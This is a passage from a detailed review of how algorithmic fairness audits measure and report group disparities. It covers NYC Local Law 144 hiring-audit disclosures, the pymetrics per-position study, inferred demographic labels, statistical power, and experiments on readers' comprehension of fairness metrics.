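The first three fields matter only if the audit recommends a fix. The other six are useful in any audit, but none covers each subgroup's size or a confidence interval, so an auditor could complete all nine and still leave readers unable to judge the evidence for a particular gap.

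The standard is also based on only one benchmark, in which Tomar chose which labels to hide and used only one simple pattern of group-dependent loss. Replacing the original logistic regression with a random forest raised the rate of changed recommendations from 37.3% to 41.1%, so auditors need to calculate their own baselines. Tomar has not yet tested the standard with the regulators and procurement reviewers it is meant for.

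### Large gaps with little evidence

Roy and colleagues created 16 prediction tasks, each for an outcome such as diabetes or sepsis. They ran each task three times, with 12,000 synthetic patients per run. They audited 15 attributes, including race, sex, age, income and housing. The models' inputs excluded these attributes but included clinical measurements correlated with them.

For each attribute, Roy and colleagues calculated the *equalised-odds difference*, which is the largest gap between any two groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate. They then shuffled the group labels 5,000 times among patients with the same outcome, to see how often chance alone produced a gap as large. The table shows six of the attributes:

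| Attribute | Average gap | People with the condition in the smallest group | Minimum detectable effect | Tasks with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood deprivation | 54 points | 7 | 67 points | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 27 points | 9 | 60 points | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 19 points | 123 | 16 points | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 11 points | 30 | 33 points | 0 of 16 |
| Disability | 10 points | 112 | 17 points | 16 of 16 |
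| Sex | 3 points | 149 | 15 points | 0 of 16 |

Ranking the 15 attributes by gap gives a different order from ranking them by number of significant results. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.56, where 1 would mean the same order. Race has a larger gap than food security but fewer significant results, because its smallest group contains few people with the condition. When Roy and colleagues divided each gap by its minimum detectable effect, the correlation rose to 0.78.

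A report could correctly state "no significant disparity by age" for all 16 tasks, but Roy and colleagues estimate that the audit could not reliably have detected a gap of less than 33 points.

Roy and colleagues call an attribute underpowered if its gap is smaller than its minimum detectable effect. Twelve of the 15 attributes are underpowered by this definition, yet seven of those 12 had significant gaps in every task. For disability, their formula implies only about a 35% chance of detecting the gap in any one task, but the test detected it in all 16. The formula is clearly too pessimistic here, probably because it counts only people with the condition in the smallest group, while the test also uses the larger groups and the false positives. The minimum detectable effect can help readers interpret a result that isn't significant, but it isn't a reason to dismiss a significant one.

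Roy and colleagues found the largest gaps for combinations of attributes, but did not test those gaps for significance. Race combined with insurance had a gap of 70 points across 14 groups, but the smallest group had an average of three people with the condition, so chance alone could produce a gap that wide.

Averages can also hide opposite changes in individual runs. Recalibrating the risk scores separately for each group changed the average gap by less than a point, but it narrowed the gap in 19 of 48 runs and widened it in 28. Threshold optimisation narrowed the gap in all 48, from an average of 51 points to 22, under a rule that accuracy could not fall below 96% of its original level. Roy and colleagues add that overall AUC, a measure of how well the scores rank patients by risk, did not fall. But moving a cut-off cannot change a ranking, so the AUC result does not show whether threshold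 optimisation levelled anyone down.

### A diagnosis that fails without warning

Some audits also try to explain a disparity. Roy and colleagues built a diagnostic to distinguish between a model that relies too heavily on misleading features and errors in the recorded outcomes. To test for the first cause, it replaces the disadvantaged group's values in chosen columns with a reference group's and measures how much the predictions change. To test for the second, it checks whether predictions disagree with the recorded outcomes more often in that group than elsewhere.

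When Roy and colleagues gave the diagnostic the right columns and planted at most one cause, it was correct in all 144 cases. When they planted a problem in the model and gave the diagnostic unrelated columns, it found the true cause in none of 48 cases. In 36 it reported no material disparity, and in the other 12 it attributed the disparity to the outcome data, which would lead a hospital to check its records when the model was at fault. Nothing in the output distinguished these results from correct ones. The diagnostic can return only one answer, so when both causes were present, it identified the model in 21 of 48 cases and the data in 27.

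An auditor who reports a cause should therefore list the columns examined, explain why they were chosen before the audit, and say whether the method can detect more than one cause. The success rates will not apply to a hospital, because Roy and colleagues wrote the program that generated the patient data and so knew which columns contained the disparity. A real auditor would have to guess.

### Missing demographic labels

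Missing labels are common in real audits. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 published audits of hiring tools in New York City. In 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and several had far more applicants without labels than with them.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing labels could matter. If x applicants have no label, any number of them might belong to a given group. In the extreme case, all of them do, and the tool either rejected or selected every one:

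selected ÷ (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (applied + x)

Suppose the lender from the earlier example approved 120 of the 400 applicants known to be women under 25, and another 100 applicants had not given their age or sex. The report would show a 30% approval rate for young women, but the true rate could be anywhere from 24% (120 of 500) to 44% (220 of 500).

By this method, 70% of the impact ratios in the New York audits could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the other applicants, 28% of the ratios could still have been below 0.8.

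An auditor can narrow the range by also reporting how many of the unlabelled applicants the lender approved. If it approved 50 of the 100, the approval rate for young women must be between 120 of 450 (27%) and 170 of 450 (38%). The lender already has this number, and publishing it would not reveal anyone's age or sex.

### Inferred demographic labels

When an organisation has no labels, an auditor can estimate them. A common method in US lending combines a person's surname, first name and address:

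P(race | surname, first name, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(first name | race) × P(area | race)

The symbol ∝ means that the auditor scales the results so that the probabilities for all races add up to 1. The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, a person's name is unrelated to where they live. This assumption is often wrong, for example when relatives with the same surname live near one another.

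In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) tested the method on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. They matched each voter to the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same postal area. The method assigned 81% of voters to the race they had reported, but it labelled 32% of Black voters as white and only 65% as Black.

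When voters were grouped by their own answers about race, the average monthly premium was $2.66 higher for Black voters than for white voters. Mislabelling should shrink this gap, because it mixes white voters into the "Black" group and Black voters into the "white" group. Xin and colleagues calculate that this mixing alone would have reduced the gap to $1.71, but the gap they measured with the inferred labels was $3.42.

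This is because both the labels and the premiums depend on where people live. The method is more likely to label someone Black if they live in a mostly Black area, and premiums in those areas were higher. The gap remained too large after Xin and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and local income, poverty and unemployment. For Asian and Hispanic voters, the unadjusted gaps from inferred labels were slightly too small. Errors in the labels therefore don't always make a disparity look smaller, and Xin and colleagues advise treating such results as a diagnostic, not a definitive measure of discrimination.

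Auditors often add to the error by turning each probability into a single label, so that someone with a 55% chance of being Black counts as Black. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) reports that in one audit of real data, this removed more than half of the signal for one combination of racial differences and about a tenth for another. Using the probabilities directly usually reduces the error if they are well calibrated, meaning that about 55% of the people given a 55% probability belong to the group.

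Inferring gender also raises the question of what the label means. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, give the example of a woman called Alex, whom a recruiter might take for a man from her name but not from her appearance. For an audit of CV screening, the gender a recruiter would perceive from the name may be more relevant than the applicant's gender identity. An auditor who uses perceived gender should call the attribute "gender perceived from name", and ideally check the labels against recruiters' perceptions.

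Dong and Wang also argue that inferring gender harms transgender and nonbinary people, by misgendering them and treating gender as something a computer can read from a name or face. They would allow it only when an audit brings a benefit that the auditor could not reasonably achieve another way, and only for group totals, never for decisions about individuals. Even then, inferred gender is unsuitable for measuring discrimination against transgender and nonbinary people, so a report that uses it should not suggest that the audit covered them.

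Some published reports state where their labels came from. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results of the HackerRank's Plagiarism Detection System* explains that sex and race were inferred and that this limits the conclusions. The same firm's audit of a hiring model, summarised in Eightfold's *Responsible AI* (2026), used more than 29 million assessments of candidates who had declared their own demographic data. When labels are self-declared, readers also need to know how many people declared nothing. When labels are inferred, readers need the method's error rate for each group, measured on people like those in the audit, because a single overall figure such as 81% can hide that the method fails to identify a third of Black people as Black.

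## What published audits of deployed systems disclose and miss

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* has made more than a hundred audits of hiring tools public. The law bars employers from using an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website.

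### What New York requires in a report

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) lists what the summary must contain. Some of it concerns the whole audit: the date, the source of the data, and when the employer began using the tool. The rest answers some of the four questions that readers have about each group:

| Question | What the summary must give | What it can leave out |
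|---|---|---|
| Who are they, and compared with whom? | Each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, compared with the most selected category | Age, disability and other protected attributes; results for each job or employer |
| How many are there? | Applicants in each category, and the number whose category is unknown | How many of the unknown applicants the tool selected |
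| How much worse do they fare? | Selection rate and impact ratio | The gap in percentage points; the number of people affected |
| How sure is the auditor? | Nothing | Confidence intervals, p-values and the smallest gap the audit could detect |

The rule mentions statistical significance only as a condition for using test data, meaning data that doesn't come from real use of the tool. Auditors may use test data if there is too little real data for a "statistically significant bias audit", a phrase the rule doesn't define.

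One of the department's sample tables shows why the missing fourth answer matters. Its only impact ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American or Alaska Native women. The tool selected seven of the 17 applicants in that group. If it had selected eight, the ratio would have been 0.90. A reader who knows the four-fifths rule would probably look at this figure first, although it comes from the smallest group in the table.

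The rule lets an auditor exclude any category below 2% of the data from the impact ratios, including those 17 women, but the auditor must give a reason and still print the category's size and selection rate. But a category's share of the data is a poor guide to both reliability and privacy. In another sample table, four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men make up 2.4% of 168 applicants, so the rule doesn't let the auditor exclude them. Three of the four scored above the median. That rate ties with Hispanic men's for the highest, so the other categories' impact ratios are calculated against it.

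That second table is for a tool that scores candidates instead of selecting them. For such tools, auditors report the share of each category that scores above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, half of each group scores above the median, and the employer interviews only the top tenth. If that tenth includes 15% of the men and 5% of the women, the published impact ratio is 1.0, but the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

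### How many employers publish audits

Few audits have appeared under New York City's Local Law 144. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. One likely reason is how the law defines a covered tool. It applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer who decides that its recruiters' judgement counts for more than the tool's output need not publish anything. When no audit is posted, an outsider can't tell whether the employer broke the law, decided that the law didn't apply, or has no such tool.

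Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding the New York audits whose missing labels they analysed. By November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted an audit, although according to an industry report more than 98% of them use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening. Some employers overwrote their old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. Of 25 reports from 2023, Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13.

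The audits themselves had many gaps and oddities:

| Feature | Share of the 116 audits |
|---|---|
| No date of first use that the researchers could find | 86% |
| No identifiable job or position | 62% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |

The law requires employers to disclose the date they first used the system, but not the job they used it for. The city's method divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1. Ratios above 1 appear when an auditor divides by another group's rate instead, often because the auditor interpreted differently which groups to include.

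The last figure sounds worse than an earlier count by Wright and colleagues, who found that 96% of 386 published impact ratios were above 0.8. Both can be right, because an audit that covers every category has 23 ratios and is counted as having a low ratio if just one of them is low. Gerchick and colleagues found no low ratios in comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group fared worse than white applicants, and the rest showed no clear pattern. Without significance tests, readers can't tell real disparities from those that arise by chance in small groups.

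The data behind a report may have little to do with the employer that posted it. Three-quarters of the reports used records from real use of the tool, but the city lets auditors combine records from several employers. Gerchick and colleagues found what looked like the same calculations for HireVue tools in reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, so a Pfizer applicant may have been reading about people who applied to JetBlue. Another 16% of reports used test data. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results contain no information about the tool.

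Companies made strong claims despite such weak evidence. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that the city keep every audit in one public archive, in a standard machine-readable format that includes the tool's version number and the dates the data covers.

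### The review of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), reports that the state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the city had found one. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

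Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. They list inadequate review of the audits themselves among the city's failings. Both work for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts many of these audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement. In January 2026, DLA Piper's lawyers warned employers to prepare for a tougher approach.

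Tougher enforcement should produce more reports, with fewer of them missing required fields. It would not produce confidence intervals or results for each job, because the rule doesn't require them.

### An audit that passed

The vendor pymetrics, which screens job applicants with online games, is a useful test of the New York format because outside researchers later studied its decisions in detail. The company's own audit is in BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023). pymetrics ran the tests on every model it had used in 2022, with the employers' applicants pooled together, and BABL AI checked the work. These are the four largest racial and ethnic groups:

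| | Applicants | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 161,030 | 55.4% | 1.000 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 48,690 | 53.8% | 0.971 |
| Asian | 167,715 | 50.8% | 0.917 |
| Black | 55,127 | 50.7% | 0.915 |

BABL AI gave the audit an overall "PASS", and it also marked "PASS" beside a criterion headed "Statistical significance". That criterion requires only that the company calculate significance with an approved test, but a reader could easily take the pass to mean that the differences were not significant. The summary gives no significance results, though the counts in the table are enough to calculate one. The gap between Black and white applicants is 4.7 percentage points, which may or may not be acceptable, but it is about 19 standard errors from zero, so chance can't explain it.

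The choice of reference group also raised the impact ratios. Native American or Alaska Native women had the highest selection rate of any combination of sex and race, at 66.7%, but there were only 729 of them, far below 2% of the data. BABL AI's summary leaves them out of the impact ratios and compares the other groups with white women, whose rate was 59.8%. The lowest ratio is then 0.87, for Asian women. With Native American or Alaska Native women as the reference, it would be 0.78, and the ratios for Asian men and Black men would also fall just below 0.8. The rate for 729 people is uncertain by three or four percentage points either way, so the true ratios might be slightly above 0.8. The city allows the exclusion and BABL AI published the rates, but readers have to find the 66.7% and calculate these ratios themselves.

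The summary also reports that 200,486 people of unknown sex and race were left out, and that BABL AI did not certify the model as "bias-free". The second warning was less prominent two years later. pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, a guide attached to BABL AI's 2025 audit of the same tool, tells readers that the results ensure "our tools are fair and unbiased". The audit itself repeats the warning that BABL AI did not certify this.

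The guide colours impact ratios from 0.9 to 1 green and labels them "No Evidence of Bias". Asian applicants fall in this band, with a ratio of 0.914. Their selection rate was 53.9%, against 59.0% for Black applicants, who had the highest rate that year. With almost 59,000 Asian applicants and 17,000 Black applicants, that gap is about 12 standard errors from zero. "No Evidence" is therefore inaccurate, and a label such as "small gap" would correct it.

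### How pooling hides a gap

Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics data from December 2018 to December 2022, covering 3.4 million applicants, 4.2 million applications, 1,746 positions and 156 employers. The pooled figures showed only small differences, but the US guidelines are meant to identify discrimination by a single employer, so the researchers tested each position separately.

The way pymetrics builds its models also gives reason to expect differences between jobs. To build a model for a position, pymetrics asks at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role to play its games. It then trains the model to tell these employees apart from random people in its database. Two employers with different staff get different models, and one model may disadvantage a group that the other does not.

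Suppose a vendor screens 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants for a warehouse and a bank:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 540 of 900 (60%) | 320 of 400 (80%) | 0.75 |
| Bank job | 28 of 100 (28%) | 240 of 600 (40%) | 0.70 |
| Both together | 568 of 1,000 (56.8%) | 560 of 1,000 (56.0%) | 1.00 |

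The tool recommends Black applicants at a much lower rate for both jobs, yet at a slightly higher rate in the pooled figures. This is because most of them applied to the warehouse, where the tool recommends a larger share of all applicants. Pooling can also hide a gap when a tool favours different groups for different jobs. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the hypothetical example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs.

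Splitting the Berkeley admissions figures by department had the opposite effect, and the overall gap against women disappeared. An auditor can't know in advance which effect splitting will have, so should report both the overall and the subgroup results.

### The test for each position

Bommasani and colleagues counted a position as having adverse impact against a group if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They tested significance with

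z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √( p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here s₁ and n₁ are the selection rate and number of applicants for the most selected group, s₂ and n₂ are those for the group of interest, and p is the selection rate of the two groups combined. A z of 1.96 or more is significant at the 5% level. For the bank job, p is 268 ÷ 700, or 0.38, and z is 0.12 ÷ 0.052, or about 2.3. With a ratio of 0.70, the job meets both conditions.

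A significant result here shows only that the gap is unlikely to be zero. For the bank job, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 0.50 to 0.97, so the true ratio might well satisfy the four-fifths rule.

Bommasani and colleagues tested hundreds of positions, so they applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction with a false discovery rate of 5%. They add that the uncorrected results may matter just as much in law, because the government may choose to investigate only employers whose positions show adverse impact. This describes enforcement fairly, but it is a poor reason to drop the correction, because picking out the worst results makes the correction necessary.

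### What the study found

The table shows the results for each group. The last column covers the positions that still showed adverse impact after the correction.

| | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected | Group's applications to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 39,986 (25.87%) |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 115,317 (14.74%) |
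| Hispanic or Latino | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 2,081 (1.56%) |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 5,232 (0.82%) |

About one in ten positions had adverse impact against Black applicants, but those positions received a quarter of Black applicants' applications. If the tool had recommended them at the same rate as the most selected group in each of those positions, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward. That is an average gap of 29 percentage points. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 applications and the average gap was 25 points. In the pooled data, each group's gap from white applicants was less than six points.

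Grouping similar jobs hid adverse impact almost as much as pooling all jobs. Of the seven named occupation groups, only one, architecture and engineering, had ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. In computer and mathematical jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, although one in six positions showed adverse impact against them.

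The figures are higher for combinations of race and sex. About 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against their own group. Some of this increase may come from the method, because the highest selection rate is more likely to be high by chance when there are more and smaller groups. By sex alone, only 17 positions showed adverse impact against women and one against men.

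Stanford University (2026) and Stanford HAI's summary both misstated one of these percentages, reporting that 26% of Black applicants had applied to jobs where the tool appeared biased. The 26% refers to applications; 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one such job. Because the same finding can appear as 10.6% of positions, 25.9% of applications or 30.7% of people, reports need to state what each percentage counts.

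### Why earlier audits found less

A 2021 audit by Christo Wilson and colleagues, with funding from pymetrics, had been more reassuring. According to Bommasani and colleagues, Wilson's team inspected seven models and confirmed that pymetrics constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. The later study is consistent with this, because a model can meet a fairness constraint on its training data and still produce a gap among actual applicants, and seven models can't represent the hundreds in use. A report on such an audit should state how many models the auditor examined, how many were in use, and whether the results come from training or from real applicants.

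The newer study also has gaps. About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, and Bommasani and colleagues did not try to infer it. They tested positions only if at least 30 applicants had reported their race. For Black applicants, this left 974 of the 1,746 positions untested. The researchers expect they underestimated the total number of people affected, which seems likely. The percentages could be too high or too low, because the untested positions may be better or worse than the tested ones.

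The researchers also had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted success at work, and did not know whom the employers hired. All the data come from one vendor that uses games, so tools that read CVs may behave differently. Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, told Stanford University that "we don't know what is causing these disparities".

pymetrics supplied the data under an agreement that let it request the removal of confidential information but not block the findings. Its owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment from Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*.

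### Rejection by every employer

Even a report with an entry for every position would miss another of the study's findings. Among people who applied to ten pymetrics positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. The company stores each person's game results and reuses them for up to 330 days, so someone who scores badly on one model is likely to score badly on similar ones. In 42 cases, different employers used the same model.

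To check that this was unusual, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which other researchers sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share rejected everywhere was close to what we would expect if the companies had decided independently. The two datasets differ in several ways, including the kinds of job, so the comparison is suggestive but not conclusive.

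The people rejected everywhere need not share a race, sex or any other protected attribute, so an audit that compares groups may not detect them. A vendor could state in one line of its report what share of people who applied to several positions were recommended for none, and what share would be expected by chance.

### Reporting hundreds of positions

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure adverse impact for each position, and note that New York's guidance appears to tell them to do the opposite. In the city's main example, an auditor merges a vendor's data from several employers into a single set of tables.

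A vendor with 1,746 positions can't expect anyone to read a set of tables for each one, but it can summarise the results. For pymetrics, the summary for Black applicants might read: "We tested 772 of our 1,746 positions and flagged 82 for adverse impact, with a false discovery rate of 5%. Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to the flagged positions, 26% of all the applications they made. We have not cleared the other 690 positions we tested. The remaining 974 had too few applicants of known race to test." Each flagged position would also get its own entry, and each employer would get the results for its own jobs.

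### What US and EU law ask for

In the US, the four-fifths rule has less legal force than its use in audits suggests. Local Law 144 sets no threshold, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". Adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation and can support a lawsuit, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may show that the tool serves a business need, and the dispute may then depend on whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. A report is therefore wrong to label a ratio of 0.79 "illegal" or one of 0.81 "compliant".

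Federal policy has also shifted against this kind of evidence. Under Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, agencies must give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a group whether or not anyone intended it. Applicants can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate-impact claims into Title VII, the main employment discrimination law, in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute. Bommasani and colleagues considered the effect on future policy unclear. If an auditor prints the counts and rates for each job, readers can use them whatever threshold regulators or courts apply later.

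The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes systems for recruiting and selecting staff as high-risk. Article 10 requires their providers to examine training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. Annex IV requires technical documentation that covers the measures used to assess potentially discriminatory impacts, the signed and dated test reports, and the system's accuracy for the specific groups it is meant to be used on.

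The documentation the Act requires is for regulators rather than applicants. It is broader than New York's list because it covers errors as well as selection rates and isn't limited to race and sex. It is also much less specific. The Act doesn't prescribe a measure of disparity, a minimum group size or a confidence interval, so two providers could document the same gap in ways that no one could compare.

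The original text applies these duties from 2 August 2026, the date Bommasani and colleagues give. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for systems such as hiring tools, to December 2027 at the latest, so the duties may start later for those systems than the original text states.

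## Experiments on whether readers understand the findings

Researchers have tested readers' understanding mostly with dashboards, written rules and groups of pictures, not with audit reports. The experiment closest to a hiring audit used FairAware, a dashboard for checking whether a job-matching system is fair.

### Spotting the worst-off group

Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, recruited 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers online. They built the dashboard around a system that suggests vacancies to 10,000 synthetic candidates. They had planted disadvantages in the data, for example by giving women two fewer skills on average. For each group, FairAware shows four metrics:

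- **Group balance:** the group's suggestion rate compared with the average rate.
- **Impact ratio:** the group's rate divided by the most privileged group's rate.
- **Consistency:** how often similar candidates get the same result.
- **What-if fairness:** how often the result would change if, say, a woman were a man.

The dashboard also combines the four into an overall score, using weights that each participant can change.

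In the main task, participants chose an attribute, such as age, and named the group that experienced the most bias. Of the 70 participants, 42 (60%) were right. Fourteen were wrong, and the remaining 14 were too vague to count either way, usually because they wrote something like "gender" without saying which gender fared worse. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 49% to 71%.

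Verheyden and colleagues are fairly positive about this result, but two in five people failed to name the group that scored worst, even though the dashboard already showed it. An audit report can prevent the most common mistake by putting the group's full name, such as "women under 25", at the top of each entry.

Verheyden and colleagues report that time on task was the only significant predictor of success, although the successful participants were also younger. They didn't assign people to spend more or less time, so the link may arise because careful people both take longer and answer better. If so, asking a hurried manager to spend another ten minutes on a report might not help.

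### How the researchers measured understanding

Participants took the same nine-question test before and after the tasks. Almost half of the marks were for explaining something in their own words, about a third for predicting what the dashboard would do, and the rest for facts. The median score rose from 39.6% to 43.2%, a difference of less than half a mark out of 12.5. The average gain was statistically significant, but some of it may come from seeing the same questions twice, since no comparison group took the test without using the dashboard.

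Questions involving FairAware's own weighted score carried 72% of the marks, and questions explicitly about the metrics' definitions carried only 16%, so a score of 43% doesn't mean that people understand only 43% of an audit. Most audit reports have no such weighted score, and a reader who can't explain how four metrics combine may still understand that a lender approved 30% of one group and 56% of another.

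The questions on the impact ratio are more relevant, because New York's hiring audits use it. Participants chose from several options what a ratio of 0.75 means. The right answer was that the disadvantaged group gets the suggestion at 75% of the privileged group's rate, for example 7.5% of women against 10% of men. The wrong answers included a quarter of the privileged group's rate, and a 75% chance of getting a suggestion regardless of the other group's rate. Of the 70 participants, 40 chose correctly before the tasks and 43 afterwards.

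Participants then had to explain the ratio in their own words, with the multiple-choice options still visible. Of the 40 who had chosen the correct option before the tasks, 16 scored zero. Some had probably guessed, and others may have understood the ratio but struggled to put it into words. The marking was also imperfect, because participants could get full marks by explaining that the ratio concerns groups and compares each with the most privileged one, without knowing what 0.75 means. Eleven of the 30 who had missed the multiple-choice question got full marks.

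Even the researchers seem to have reversed the meaning of the impact ratio. When they discuss how misunderstandings could mislead a group discussion, they write that a high ratio indicates unfairness, but by their own definition a low one does. A sentence that gives both rates, such as "7.5% of women and 10% of men", is much harder to misinterpret in this way.

In interviews before the main experiment, two of five people overlooked a warning that a group was small and began interpreting its results as usual. Two found the four-fifths rule confusing, and one wondered whether an overall score of 77% meant that the system treats 77 people out of 100 fairly. Verheyden and colleagues then removed the rule from the pop-up text and, for small groups, showed only the group's name, its size and the label "not enough data". They didn't test whether these changes improved understanding. Hiding the figures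 prevents one misreading, but readers then can't see how large the gap might be. An auditor could instead print "unresolved" before the figures, where readers will see it first.

### Feeling informed and being informed

Participants also rated how well they understood the dashboard. The table shows how these ratings, and their scores on the test after the tasks, correlated with other answers. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

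| | Correlation with felt understanding | Correlation with test score |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with fairness metrics | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Familiarity with graphs | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Familiarity with statistics | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Mental effort and strain | −0.43 | −0.17 |

People felt they understood the dashboard when its contents were familiar and the work felt easy. Their ratings of their own understanding had a correlation of only 0.26 with their test scores, so a manager who says a report is clear may have misread it.

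Verheyden and colleagues have only weak evidence for their further conclusion that familiarity did not help actual understanding. With 70 people, a correlation of 0.20 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.04 to 0.41, so familiarity could have had no effect or a moderate one. Familiarity with graphs was significantly related to test scores, about as strongly as felt understanding was.

The professionals did no better than the job seekers on any of the main measures. But with 35 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 15 percentage points or more in test scores. The result is a reason not to assume that human-resources staff can interpret fairness metrics without help, but it doesn't show that the two groups are equally good at it.

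Test scores also did not predict who found the worst-off group. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), an experiment on explanations of AI decisions, had a similar result. In one condition, 23 participants correctly predicted at least 16 of an AI system's 20 decisions, but only 12 of them could state the rule it followed. Nine described a different rule and two reported no pattern.

In an audit, then, pointing to the right row of a table is weak evidence of understanding. It may be enough for a manager who only has to pass the finding to a specialist, but a manager choosing between a fix that narrows the gap in selection rates and one that narrows the gap in errors needs to know what each measure counts. Verheyden and colleagues suggest building short questions into the tool, such as whether the overall score would rise or fall if one group's balance got worse. A company could also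 check understanding before an audit meeting by asking each person to say in one sentence who fares worse, compared with whom, and by how much.

### Which definitions people misapply

Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, tested whether members of the US public could apply a written fairness rule. They asked nine questions about each rule. In one, 100 men and 200 women apply for a job, ten men get offers, and participants must work out how many women should get one. Under *demographic parity*, which requires equal selection rates, the answer is 20. Participants also had to say whether the rule always lets the employer choose only the most qualified applicants (it does not).

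In the first study, 147 people answered nine questions about demographic parity and got an average of 6.2 right. Most questions had only two possible answers, so someone guessing would have gotten about four right.

In the second study, Saha and colleagues assigned each of 349 people to one of four rules about hiring men and women. The last column compares scores with those for demographic parity, after adjusting for education.

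| Rule | What must be equal for men and women | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of applicants who get offers | – |
| Equal false positive rates | Share of unqualified applicants who get offers | −5 points |
| Equalised odds | Both error rates | −8 points |
| Equal false negative rates | Share of qualified applicants who do not get offers | −11 points |

Only the 11-point difference was significant after correction for multiple tests. Several participants said they didn't understand why an employer would reject qualified people, and Saha and colleagues think this distracted the participants from the rule.

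The difference may be smaller than 11 points, though. Saha and colleagues dropped questions that did not fit well with the others, which left seven on demographic parity and four on false negative rates. The four included a larger share of multiple-choice questions, which are harder to guess correctly. Someone who guessed every answer would score about 43% on the demographic parity questions and 38% on the false negative rate questions, so the mix of questions could account for up to about five of the 11 points.

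An auditor can avoid the awkward wording of a false negative rate by reporting the true positive rate, which gives the same information. "The tool selected 80% of qualified women and 90% of qualified men" is probably easier to follow than "the tool rejected 20% of qualified women and 10% of qualified men", but Saha and colleagues did not compare the two wordings.

Half of the participants in the second study admitted relying at least partly on their own ideas of fairness, although they had been told to use only the rule. Compared with other participants, they were less able to explain the rule and disliked it slightly less. Saha and colleagues therefore think that most of them had failed to understand the rule, not rejected it. Readers of an audit may also substitute their own ideas of fairness. Someone who believes that fairness means hiring the best-qualified applicants may read "no disparity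 in selection rates" as a statement about qualifications. The entry can guard against this by stating what the measure leaves out, for example: "This comparison does not take qualifications into account."

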